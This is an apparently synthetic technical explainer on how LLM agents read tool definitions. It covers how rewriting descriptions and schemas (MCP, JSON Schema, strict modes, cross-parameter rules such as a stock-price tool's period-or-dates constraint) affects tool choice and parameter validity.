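# Rewriting API descriptions so that LLM agents choose the right tool and fill in valid parameters

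## How a model reads a tool definition and writes a call

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, search a company's orders or issue a refund. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs the model can request by name. The model writes a short structured request, other software runs the program, and the output returns to the model as text. This is called tool calling, tool use or function calling. An agent is a language model that works on a task this way, often over many calls.

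The model receives a definition of each tool, which consists of a name, a natural-language description, and an input schema (a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters). Many tools do little more than call an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Rewriting API descriptions means changing the text but not the program, in the hope that agents will choose the right tool more often and pass it values that work.

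Much of the recent research concerns tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use tools provided by servers. Anyone can publish an MCP server, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 of them for *From Docs to Descriptions*. The person who writes a tool definition therefore often doesn't know which model will read it or which other tools the model will have.

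### The parts of a definition

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather tool as its first example. A version with one more parameter looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Returns present conditions for one place. Gives no forecasts.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and country, for example Lima, Peru"
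      },
      "unit": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
        "description": "Temperature scale. Celsius if omitted"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The `name` is the identifier the model repeats to call the tool. Names should be unique within a server, though two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. The first `description` covers the tool as a whole. Everything under `inputSchema` is written in JSON Schema, a standard notation for what a piece of JSON data may contain. Its `properties` list the parameters, each with a type and a description, and the `enum` restricts `unit` to two strings. The `required` list names the parameters that every call must contain, so `location` is required and `unit` is optional. Anthropic and OpenAI call the schema `input_schema` and `parameters`, respectively, but the parts are the same.

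Software can check a call against the schema and reject one that lacks a `location` or gives the `unit` as "kelvin". This check won't catch a bare "Lima" that might mean the city in Ohio, because the request for a country appears only in the prose. The warning about forecasts also appears only there, and so may cross-parameter constraints, which are rules such as "pass A or B, never both".

### From the user's question to the result

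*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a user who asks for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025. The client, the application that connects the model to the server, first requests the server's list of tools. It then puts the tool definitions into the model's context, the text available to the model when it generates a reply.

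Commercial APIs do much the same with definitions that a developer sends with a request. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how the company's API builds them into a system prompt (the instructions that precede the conversation). OpenAI's *Function calling* describes injecting them into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on. Definitions therefore take up space in the context, and developers pay for them as input tokens. The candidate set is the set of tools whose definitions are in the context when the model chooses.

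Next, the model selects a tool from the candidate set, or none. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude models by default call a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the answer isn't already in the context. They reply directly when the request is ordinary conversation or calls for stable knowledge. Developers can force some models to call a particular tool, but the API returns an error if they try this with Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. With these models, the wording of the prompt and the tool definitions is the main way to influence which of the available tools the model chooses.

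In the Apple case the model picks `get_financial_statement` and turns to parameter filling, the choice of which parameters to pass and with what values. It writes the arguments as JSON:

```json
{"ticker": "AAPL", "financial_type": "quarterly_income_statement"}
```

Apple's ticker symbol probably comes from the model's training, but the exact string `quarterly_income_statement` almost certainly has to come from the definition.

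At this point, the tool has not run. Some APIs offer constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing any token that would break the schema. The client may check the finished arguments, and MCP requires the server to check them. A call that breaks a rule of the schema or the server causes a validation failure.

MCP classifies errors by how likely the model is to be able to fix them. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a protocol error, which clients may show to the model. A flight search with a past departure date produces a tool execution error, which clients should show to the model so that it can correct the date. Model Context Protocol (2025) clarified in its November revision that failed input checks are tool execution errors. The proposal behind the change, Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, argued that models can use the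 error message to retry without human help.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that Claude usually retries an invalid call two or three times before it gives up and apologises. It also says that an invalid call usually means the model had too little information, and that the best response during development is to write more detailed descriptions.

If the arguments pass validation, the server runs the program and the client adds the result to the context. The model then answers the user or makes another call. The record of calls, arguments, results, and errors is an execution trace, and several methods for rewriting descriptions start from one.

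### What the model has to go on

Wang and colleagues put the model's position formally. A tool has four parts:

`tool = ⟨name, description, schema, implementation⟩`

The model sees a tool's name, description and schema but not its implementation, so it can't check the source code as a programmer could when unsure what a function does. In an idealised account, given a user's query *q*, the model picks the tool *t* with the highest value of P(*t* | *q*, name, description, schema), or no tool if every candidate falls below some threshold. In practice, it generates a tool's name token by token, like any other text.

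A model sometimes has information about a tool beyond its definition. Anthropic trains Claude on the schemas of some of the company's own tools, such as the one for running shell commands, and any model's training data will include text about well-known public software. Results and error messages also provide information once the model has made a call. But before the first call to an unfamiliar tool, the definition is the only evidence the model has, and this is the usual situation with a newly published server. For this reason, Hasan and colleagues treat a description as both a specification of what the tool does and a prompt that shapes what the model does next.

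Selection can fail in three ways, and parameter filling can fail after a perfectly good selection. With the weather tool above in the candidate set, the failures look like this:

| Error | What the user wants | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed call | To know whether to take an umbrella today in Lima | Answers from general knowledge of the climate |
| Wrong tool | The same | Calls a tool for historical climate averages |
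| Needless call | The meaning of "overcast" | Calls `get_weather` |
| Bad parameter value | "The weather", with no place given | Calls `get_weather` for New York |

The last row follows a case in Anthropic's documentation, which warns that a model may guess a required value that the user never supplied. The call is valid, so the server runs it and the user gets a correct report for the wrong city. An optional or free-text value can also be wrong without causing an error. When Anthropic launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries, which biased the results. Anthropic steered the model away from this by improving the tool's description, as *Writing effective tools for agents* recounts.

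### Newton's law and the missing title

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) open with a case of this silent kind in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, which introduces Trace-Free+, a model that rewrites descriptions. The example tool, `publication_year.find`, has the description "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published" and takes a parameter called `work_title`.

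A user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation. The agent picks the right tool and passes "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. The value is a string, as the schema requires, and a sensible reading of the request, but it is wrong because it names a law and the tool needs the name of a book. When the description specifies that the API needs the "full title", the agent correctly passes *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Newton set out the law.

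The agent evidently already had the information about where Newton published the law, and two words in the description were enough to make the agent use it. A stricter schema would have helped little, since both titles are strings and nobody can list every scientific work in an `enum`. Guo and colleagues use the case to illustrate how a repair works, so it doesn't show how often repairs succeed.

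They argue that such failures happen because people wrote most descriptions for other developers. A developer who reads "work title" has background knowledge, can try a call and see what comes back, and can resolve an ambiguity the writer never noticed. So writers leave constraints unstated, which is mostly harmless for human readers. An agent reads the same description in the middle of a task, possibly among a hundred others, and may be unable to tell two vague ones apart.

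Anthropic and OpenAI both advise, in effect, writing for a reader with less background. Anthropic suggests describing the tool as one would to a new colleague. OpenAI's "intern test" is whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model receives. If not, the answers to that person's questions belong in the prompt. Anthropic's example of a poor description is "Gets the stock price for a ticker." Its better version adds which stock exchanges count, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, when to use the tool, and that it returns nothing else about the company.

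Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance", but gives no figures to support this. It also says refined tool descriptions helped Claude Sonnet 3.5 reach a then-record score on a coding benchmark, without reporting how much they contributed. OpenAI suggests shortening descriptions when token limits are a problem. The advice is plausible, but testing it requires controlled comparisons, which researchers have since run.

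### Documentation in place of demonstrations

In 2023, the usual way to teach a model to use a tool was to put worked examples in its prompt, each pairing a request with the correct use of the tool. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether manuals could replace these examples. They renamed 200 Google Cloud commands to make sure that the models had never seen the tools, but kept the logic and the original manuals. They set 50 questions that each needed at least two commands, and scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards correct commands and penalises wrong ones.

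Without examples or manuals, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.13, mostly from ordinary Linux commands it had already learned. The best set of examples raised the score to 0.19, while manuals alone raised it to 0.45. Adding examples to the manuals brought no further gain (0.42 to 0.44). In one case, a model given only examples wrote the flag `-P`, which belongs to a different and better-known command, instead of `--port`. It wrote the correct flag when given the manual.

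The models are long obsolete, and 0.45 is a poor score. The result also concerns the presence of documentation more than its quality, because Hsieh and colleagues deliberately left Google's original text unchanged. They varied only its length, cutting each manual off after a set number of words. Scores rose up to about 600 words and then fell, an early sign that longer documentation is not always better.

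### How studies measure success

The simplest measure is selection accuracy, the share of decisions in which the model picks the tool named in a reference answer, or rightly picks none. When a task needs several tools, a single mark of right or wrong is too coarse, and F1 is more useful. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's calls that belong to the reference answer, and recall (*R*) is the share of the reference calls that the model made:

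`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

If the reference contains calls A and B and the model makes calls A, C and D, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4.

Argument matching compares the values in a call with reference values. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, does this by parsing the call's syntax, without running the call. This method can reject valid calls if the reference leaves out acceptable answers, and Anthropic warns against checkers that fail a response over punctuation or phrasing.

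Execution success measures only whether the call ran without an error. A call with a date in a format the server rejects fails, but a call that gets the weather for the wrong city still counts as a success. Guo and colleagues use a stricter version that also requires the right tool.

Task success measures whether the agent completed the user's whole request correctly. It tends to be lower than success per call because errors accumulate. If three calls each succeed 90% of the time, independently, all three succeed only about 73% of the time.

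Studies report improvements on these measures either in percentage points or relative to the starting rate, and the two are easy to confuse. On 100 queries to a film database, Guo and colleagues raised the share of fully successful queries from 49.5% to 74.9%. That is a gain of 25.4 percentage points, or 51.3% of the starting rate, and the paper's text quotes the relative figure. A rise from 5% to about 7.6% would be nearly the same relative gain but only 2.6 points.

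## A stock-price tool that accepts either a period or a date range

Some tools have rules that link several parameters, and a call can break such a rule even when each value is valid on its own. Hasan and colleagues open their study with one such tool, `get_historical_stock_prices`, from a popular MCP server for Yahoo Finance.

In their scenario, an engineer called Alex connects the server to an agent that answers questions about investment portfolios. The agent handles "show the last month of prices" well, and the team ships it. Days later, users start asking questions like "What happened around last March?" Replies slow down and costs rise. The execution traces show that the agent keeps requesting several years of prices, all of which the model has to read.

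### Why the agent asks for years of prices

The tool's description includes the sentence "Either Use period parameter or use start and end" but doesn't define `start` or `end` as parameters or give a date format. Glama's *get_historical_stock_prices*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, shows a live tool with the same sentence. That tool's input schema has only a required `ticker` parameter and optional `period` and `interval` parameters.

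An agent that needs prices for March therefore has to use `period`, which accepts eleven values: nine lengths from `1d` to `10y`, `ytd` (the year to date) and `max`. Every window ends today. If a user asks about "last March" in December 2026 and means March 2026, the shortest window that covers it is `ytd`, which returns more than 200 trading days when the user wants about 20. If the user means March 2025, the agent needs `2y`. A question about March 2024 needs `5y`, because no value falls between two years and five.

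Hasan and colleagues argue that the description causes the failure. Without concrete parameter names, the model can't determine how to request a bounded range, so it falls back on `period` and often picks one that is too broad. But the schema on Glama's page is also part of the explanation, because it has no parameter for a date. Better wording might stop the agent from choosing `5y` where `1y` would do, but it can't make the tool return data for March alone. An accurate rewrite of this description would delete the mention of `start` and `end` and add that every period ends today.

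The stray sentence probably comes from yfinance, the Python library for Yahoo Finance data. The valid periods and intervals listed in the tool's description match those in the library's documentation page *PriceHistory class*, and the function described there does take `start` and `end`. Whoever wrote the server seems to have copied text about a function that has more parameters than the tool has.

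The library's rule has also changed. In July 2023, its wiki page *Ticker* had a warning not to mix `period` with `start` or `end`. The documentation now allows combining them, for example to get a window of a given length from a start date. A rule copied into a tool description can therefore go out of date even if the tool doesn't change.

Glama also scores tool definitions, and it gives this one 5 out of 5 for how well the description explains the parameters. It gives the tool 3 for usage guidelines, which is where it comments that `start` and `end` are missing from the schema.

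### What the fork changed

Alex's team then tries a fork, a modified copy of the server. Its version of the tool takes `start_date` and `end_date`, which the description says must be in yyyy-mm-dd format. In the scenario, the agent now requests only the dates it needs, which reduces the data, the delay and the cost.

But the fork also removed `period` and the either-or rule, so it changed the interface as well as the wording. Any of these changes might have helped. The new parameters are the most likely cause of the improvement, because without them no wording could have produced a call for a single month.

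Hasan and colleagues use the story to motivate their audit of 856 tools. They describe the failure as common in real deployments but give no call counts, token counts or response times for either version, so the story illustrates how a description might mislead an agent but doesn't measure how much a better one helps.

### Rules that link parameters

Constraints between parameters, such as "use `period` or the two dates", were a problem for software engineers long before agents. *Specification and Automated Analysis of Inter-Parameter Dependencies in Web APIs* (Martin-Lopez, Segura and colleagues, 2020) summarises a catalogue of these constraints published in 2019, for which researchers at the University of Seville reviewed 2,557 operations in 40 web APIs, including those of YouTube, PayPal and Google Maps. They found 633 constraints, which appeared in 34 of the APIs (85%) but only 248 of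 the operations (9.7%). The most common kind linked two query parameters in an operation that reads data.

The catalogue has seven types. In the formulas below, *a* means "the call contains parameter *a*", and the symbols are ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not), → (requires) and ↔ (both or neither).

| Type | Formula | Share of constraints | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One requires another | a → b | 35% | GitHub: `content_id` requires `content_type` |
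| At least one | a ∨ b | 3% | Google Maps Places: `query` or `type` |
| Exactly one | (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b) | 17% | Last.fm: an artist's name (`artist`) or ID (`mbid`) |
| All or none | a ↔ b | 6% | Yelp: `latitude` and `longitude` |
| At most one | ¬(a ∧ b) | 18% | Flickr: `single_photo` or `count` |
| Arithmetic or relational | for example, a ≥ b | 17% | Twitter: `max_id` ≥ `since_id` |
| Complex | a mixture of the above | 4% | Stripe: `subscription_trial_end` requires exactly one of `subscription_items` and `subscription` |

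The rules can also depend on a parameter's value. In a Google Maps example from the researchers' ISA Group, a search ranked by distance must leave out `radius`. Some rules cover more than two parameters. YouTube's search operation has four optional filters and allows at most one of them, so only 5 of the 16 possible combinations are valid.

Most of these rules exist only as prose. In 2020, OpenAPI, the usual language for describing web APIs, had no formal way to express them, and its documentation advised developers to explain them in a parameter's description. A request to add support, opened in January 2015, had more than 260 votes when Martin-Lopez and colleagues wrote their paper. Anyone who turns such an API into a tool for agents needs to copy the descriptions to keep the rules.

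*Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) shows some of what is lost when a model sees a function's signature (its list of parameters) without its documentation. Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs, and in this study a language model first worked out which inputs each function accepts. When the model saw only signatures, 99.6% of its specifications passed a check against those signatures, but they left out every relationship between parameters. When it saw only the documentation, 15.4% failed the check, compared with 1.2% when it had both. The Yahoo Finance tool likewise has a rule about its parameters that appears in the prose but not in the signature.

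### The rule in logic and in JSON Schema

Suppose a repaired tool offers both options. Write *p* for `period`, *s* for `start_date` and *e* for `end_date`. The rule "either a period, or both dates" is then:

`(p ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬e) ∨ (¬p ∧ s ∧ e)`

The rule can also be written as "both dates or neither, and exactly one of `period` and `start_date`". This version combines two of the catalogue's types, so it counts as complex. Three optional parameters give eight combinations, and the rule allows two. The last column of the table below shows how yfinance's function, which is more permissive, treats each combination.

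| `period` | `start_date` | `end_date` | Under the rule | In yfinance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no | no | no | Invalid | The past month |
| yes | no | no | Valid | That period, up to now |
| no | yes | no | Invalid | From that date to now |
| no | no | yes | Invalid | From 99 years ago to that date |
| no | yes | yes | Valid | The range between the dates |
| yes | yes | no | Invalid | A window of that length after the date |
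| yes | no | yes | Invalid | A window of that length before the date |
| yes | yes | yes | Invalid | No documented meaning |

JSON Schema can express the rule with two keywords. `dependentRequired` makes one parameter compulsory when another is present, and `oneOf` demands that exactly one of several conditions holds:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticker": {"type": "string"},
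    "period": {"type": "string", "enum": ["1mo", "1y", "5y"]},
    "start_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "end_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
  },
  "required": ["ticker"],
  "dependentRequired": {
    "start_date": ["end_date"],
    "end_date": ["start_date"]
  },
  "oneOf": [
    {"required": ["period"]},
    {"required": ["start_date"]}
  ]
}
```

(The list of periods is shortened here.) An easy mistake is to drop `dependentRequired` and list both dates in the second branch of `oneOf`. That version accepts `period` with a single stray date, because the call matches only the first branch and `oneOf` requires exactly one match.

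The live tool also has a default period of `1mo`, so a call with no range is valid. To keep that behaviour, a developer can replace the `oneOf` with `"not": {"required": ["period", "start_date"]}`, which allows three combinations instead of two. However, a model that copies the default `"period": "1mo"` into a call with two dates makes that call invalid.

The other types of constraint work similarly, with `anyOf` for "at least one" and `not` for "at most one". Arithmetic constraints are the exception because standard JSON Schema has no keyword that compares two values in the same call. The server therefore has to check that `end_date` falls after `start_date`. Some commercial APIs also reject any tool whose schema has `oneOf` at the top level.

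### A description that covers a single date

A Yahoo Finance tool with documentation on Mintlify keeps both options and states the rule in a line: `period` for relative ranges or `start` and `end` for absolute dates, but not both. That settles which parameters go together. An agent also needs to know what to do with a request that fits neither option, and the most likely one is a request with only one date. A fuller description could look like this:

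```text
Returns past prices for one stock. Set the time range in ONE of two ways:
- period: for a range that ends today, such as "the past month" (1mo).
- start_date AND end_date: for any other range, such as "last March".
Never combine period with a date, and never pass only one date.
```

Dates are YYYY-MM-DD. Results stop the day BEFORE end_date, so for all
of March 2026 pass 2026-03-01 and 2026-04-01.

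If the user gives only one date:
- "since 4 May": start_date is 4 May, end_date is tomorrow.
- "on 4 May": start_date is 4 May, end_date is 5 May.
- "up to 4 May": ask the user where the range should begin.
```

The middle paragraph is there because yfinance includes the start date in its results but not the end date. If a model passes 31 March as the end date for March, the results omit the last trading day of the month without an error.

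The three single-date cases need different treatment because the user means something different in each. "Since" implies a range that runs to the present. The agent can fill in that range only if it knows today's date, so the client should put the date in the context. "Up to" gives no start date, and a server that passed the request straight to yfinance could get decades of prices.

### Text, schema or a different tool

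Stating the rule in text is the easiest fix, but it works only if the model follows the rule. *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models* (Skripko, 2025) tested this with 750 cases. In each case, the model had one function, and one parameter's description contained a format rule, such as "a value must not contain punctuation". No model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, followed more than 80% of the rules. Results varied widely by rule. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.1 scored 96% on word counts and 24% on a rule about spacing.

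These scores probably understate how well current models follow ordinary rules, because the tested models are more than a year old and Skripko removed the rules and tasks that models found easy. The rules also concern one parameter at a time. Anthropic's newest models at the time often asked the user for clarification when they were unsure about a format, so Skripko added a system message that forbade it. When a request gives a single date, such as "up to 4 May", asking is the right response, but a test set up this way would count it as a failure.

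Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing cross-parameter constraints in *Getting the Parameters Right*. Their benchmark, ParamBench, has 1,022 tasks built on 81 cloud-networking APIs. The model receives the correct tool and only has to fill in the parameters. Some fields depend on others. For example, `NextHopId` is required when `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Yu and colleagues note that such rules are rarely machine-readable in production APIs and mostly appear in the field descriptions instead.

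Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, matched the whole reference answer in 29% to 41% of the test calls. This measure is strict, because one wrong field fails the call. When scored field by field, the same models reached an F1 between 66% and 81%.

In a separate audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema, so a schema check would have caught very few of the failures. The models may still have ignored constraints, since a call that breaks a rule written only in a description still passes the schema. For example, one task asks for database metrics from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time, but the API expects UTC, so the correct start is 19:00 the day before. A model that forgets to convert the time sends a range that passes the schema but covers the wrong hours.

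There is little direct evidence on how often models break an either-or rule. ParamBench can't isolate the effect of linked parameters, because its hardest tasks also involve nested objects and values from earlier calls. Four older benchmarks that Yu and colleagues compare it with have no conditional rules.

The same rule could instead go in a schema. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) wrote one contract for each tool, including conditional fields, and generated both a prose version and a JSON Schema from it, so both carried the same information. They gave a model eight software-debugging tasks. With schemas instead of prose, the mean number of invalid calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, and calls that failed when the tool ran fell from 0.54 to zero. But valid calls that made no progress rose from 0.93 to 3.03, so the total for all three kinds of failure barely changed,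 from 6.86 to 6.75.

The model completed no task in either condition. It had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the larger models people use for agents. Still, it is what one would expect from the stock tool, where a schema can reject `period` combined with dates, but `period: "5y"` would still pass for a question about one month.

A schema turns a silent mistake into an error, which gives the agent a chance to retry. The error has to explain what to fix, but generic validators often report only that the arguments matched none or several of the `oneOf` branches. A server can return a clearer message of its own, such as "Pass either `period` alone or both dates without `period`."

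The remaining option is to change the parameters so that the bad combination can't occur. OpenAI recommends this in its advice on defining functions, using the example `toggle_light(on: bool, off: bool)`. Those two booleans allow four calls, two of which make no sense, while a single `on` parameter allows only the two valid ones.

The stock tool could be redesigned in several ways. The fork's design is the simplest. It has two required dates and no `period`, but the model then has to work out the dates for "the past month". Another design keeps one tool with a required `range` parameter that holds either `{"period": "1mo"}` or an object with both dates. The schema still has to offer a choice between two shapes, but no longer at the top level. A third design takes `start_date` and a positive number of days, which also rules out a range that ends before it begins.

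Splitting the tool in two gives each version a short list of required parameters, but the agent then has to choose the right one. One Yahoo Finance server has separate tools for a single date, a date range and historical prices. Glama's *get historical stock prices* gives the historical prices tool 2 out of 5 for usage guidelines because its description doesn't indicate when to use each tool.

| Remedy | `period` together with dates | End before start |
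| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule in the description | Possible if the model disobeys | Possible |
| Rule in the schema | Validation rejects it | Possible |
| Two required dates | No `period` to pass | Possible |
| Start date and number of days | No `period` to pass | Ruled out |
| Two separate tools | No tool takes both | Possible in one tool |

For a developer who controls the tool, redesign is usually the best choice, with a description to explain what the parameters can't express, such as the missing first date. Alex's team needed a fork because they didn't control the server. They could instead have put a small program between the agent and the original server to accept two dates, request the shortest period that covers them, and discard the prices outside the range. The server would still send months of unneeded data, but only the March prices would enter the model's context.

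## Strict schema modes and the invalid calls they let through

A schema check usually runs after the model finishes writing a call. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer a strict mode, which applies the schema while the model is still writing. Developers turn it on by adding `"strict": true` to a tool's definition. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Claude might pass `"two"` or `"2"` without strict mode, but passes the number `2` with it.

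OpenAI recommends always enabling strict mode. But strict mode guarantees only the form of a call, and Yu and colleagues found in their audit that frontier models rarely get the form wrong.

### From a schema to a masked token

A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then samples one of them. Constrained decoding intervenes between the two. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the procedure:

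1. Before the model writes anything, software converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, including nested ones.
2. After each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This step is the mask.
4. It samples from the tokens that remain, and returns to step 2.

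If *p(t)* is the model's original probability for a valid token *t*, its new probability is

`p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all valid tokens u)`

Suppose the model has written `{"passengers": ` for the booking tool. With made-up probabilities, the next step could look like this:

| Next token | Before the mask | Valid | After the mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `"` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `2` | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
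| `null` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `3` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

Without the mask, the model would probably have started a string. The mask forces it to write a digit, but it writes `2` rather than `3` only because it already gave `2` a higher probability. The grammar contains no information about how many people are travelling. If the user never mentioned a number, the mask still excludes `null`, so the model outputs a number anyway.

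In OpenAI's 2024 tests, a model trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time, and constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Constrained decoding also delayed the first request with each new schema, usually by less than 10 seconds at the time. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* says that the company keeps each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and that changing only names or descriptions doesn't force a new compilation. Developers can therefore rewrite descriptions without causing this delay again.

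The guarantee has a few exceptions. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, or reach its output limit before finishing the JSON. Claude may also return an `enum` value with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3", and a server that compares strings exactly will reject it. With OpenAI's fine-tuned models, strict mode switches off when the model makes several calls in one turn.

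### The schema keywords each mode accepts

Both modes accept only part of JSON Schema. The table combines Anthropic's list with the one in OpenAI's *Structured outputs*. Anthropic's list doesn't mention the conditional keywords in the last two rows, so those entries come from a comparison by dottxt, a competing vendor.

| Keyword | What it expresses | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
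| `required` | Fields that every call must contain | Must list every field | May leave fields out |
| `additionalProperties` | Whether unlisted fields may appear | Must be `false` | Must be `false` |
| `enum` | A fixed set of values | Yes | Yes, but capitals may differ |
| `format`, `pattern` | The form of a string, such as a date | Yes | Yes, if the pattern is simple |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | Limits on a number | Yes | No |
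| `anyOf` | At least one of several schemas | Only below the top level | Not beside `type` or `properties` |
| `allOf` | All of several schemas | No | With restrictions |
| `oneOf` | Exactly one of several schemas | No | No |
| `not` | Anything except a given schema | No | No |
| `dependentRequired`, `dependentSchemas` | Rules that apply when a field is present | No | No |
| `if`, `then`, `else` | Rules that depend on a condition | No | No |

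Strict modes omit nearly every keyword that can express a cross-parameter constraint. OpenAI attributes its omissions to "performance or technical reasons". Anthropic's limits suggest how quickly the required computation can grow. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, so Anthropic allows at most 24 optional parameters across all strict schemas in a request. It also limits each request to 16 parameters with alternative types and 20 strict tools.

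In the OpenAI developer forum post *oneOf, allOf Usage has problems with strict mode*, yitopeligo described a tool called `create_where_clause`, whose `operator` parameter had to come with exactly one of `operands`, `operand` and `expression`. The schema expressed this rule with `oneOf`, which the API accepted until the developer enabled strict mode. The API then returned the error "'oneOf' is not permitted". A reply suggested `anyOf`, but that wouldn't have been enough by itself, because the rule was at the top level of the schema, where OpenAI rejects `anyOf` too.

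The repaired schema for the stock-price tool has the same problem, since it relies on `oneOf` and `dependentRequired`. The design with a single `range` parameter avoids it, and its schema fits the published rules of both modes:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "ticker": {"type": "string"},
    "range": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
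            "period": {"type": "string", "enum": ["1mo", "1y", "5y"]}
          },
          "required": ["period"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "start_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
            "end_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
          },
          "required": ["start_date", "end_date"],
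          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["ticker", "range"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Neither alternative allows extra fields, so no value of `range` can match both, and `anyOf` has the same effect here as `oneOf`. Under this grammar, the model can't combine a period with a date or pass a single date.

When a developer sets `strict` to true and the schema contains an unsupported keyword, both APIs return an error. Leaving `strict` out is riskier. OpenAI's Responses API, which GPT-6 Astra requires for tool calls, then tries to convert the schema to a strict one and falls back to best-effort calling if it can't. A developer who adds `dependentRequired` to a working schema could therefore lose the enforcement of types and required fields, and the new rule wouldn't be enforced during generation either. When this fallback happens, the response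 contains `strict: false`.

A rule that the grammar can't express can go in the description. Anthropic's software libraries do this automatically for structured replies. They turn a field with `minimum: 100` into a plain integer and add the text `{minimum: 100}` to its description, and helpers that validate the reply then check the number. A developer can do the same by hand for a tool and word the rule more clearly.

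Anthropic's checks accept schemas with free-form parameters, such as a `filters` object whose keys depend on the database, but these schemas silently lose data. A strict schema must list every key, so Claude can only return an empty object `{}` for such a parameter. The call is valid, but a search tool that received it would presumably return unfiltered results. Anthropic's fix is to replace the object with a list of key and value pairs.

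### Omitted, null and default values

In Anthropic's mode, an optional field works as it does in ordinary JSON Schema. OpenAI's mode requires every field, so a developer who wants an optional one has to let it accept `null`, JSON's marker for "no value":

```json
"unit": {
  "type": ["string", "null"],
  "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit", null],
  "description": "Temperature scale. Pass null if the user has no preference"
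}
```

OpenAI's example of a nullable enum parameter leaves `null` out of the `enum`. A standard validator would reject null under that schema because a value has to satisfy both `type` and `enum`. If a server validates calls itself, its schema should list `null` in both.

A model can now express "no preference" in three ways:

| The model | Arguments for Lima | What the server has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
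| Omits the field | `{"location": "Lima, Peru"}` | Apply its own default |
| Passes null | `{"location": "Lima, Peru", "unit": null}` | Treat null as "not given" |
| Passes the default | `{"location": "Lima, Peru", "unit": "celsius"}` | Use the value |

For the weather tool, all three should produce a report in Celsius. The schema can also contain a `default` keyword, but in JSON Schema this is only a note for the reader. A validator doesn't normally fill in the value, so the server still needs code to do it.

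The difference between omitting a field and passing null matters more when a tool changes data. For example, an `update_contact` tool might have the fields `email` and `phone`. In many such APIs, omitting `phone` keeps the old number and passing null deletes it. If a user only wants to change the email address, a model in OpenAI's strict mode still has to write something for `phone`, and null is the obvious choice. The developer can have the client remove null fields before it forwards the call, but then the agent can't delete a number on purpose unless the tool has a separate parameter for this, such as `fields_to_clear`.

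Null also interferes with cross-parameter constraints. `dependentRequired` checks only whether a field is present, and a null field counts as present. If the stock tool kept three separate nullable fields for the period and the two dates, OpenAI's grammar would accept all eight combinations of null and real values, including the six that break the rule. A poster in *Need Help with Conditional Optional Fields in OpenAI JSON Schema* wanted a `convo` field to appear only when a contradiction came from a transcription. Strict mode couldn't express that condition, and the advice was again to require the field and allow null. The condition then has to go in the description.

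Anthropic suggests another approach for developers who exceed its limit on optional parameters. If a parameter has a sensible default, they can make it required and have Claude write the default explicitly. This makes the grammar smaller, but the model then has to supply a value on every call that the server could previously fill in, so the description has to state the default and when to use a different value.

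### A required value that the user never gave

Suppose a user asks for a refund on "my last order", and the refund tool has a required string called `order_id`. Before the call, the model can ask the user for the ID or look it up with another tool. Once it starts writing a strict call, it can't complete the call without an `order_id`, and the grammar accepts any string. A `pattern` can make matters worse by forcing an invented ID into the format of a real one, such as `ORD-` followed by five digits.

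OpenAI warns that a model can make up values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to follow the schema. The warning is about structured replies, but the mechanism is the same for tool calls.

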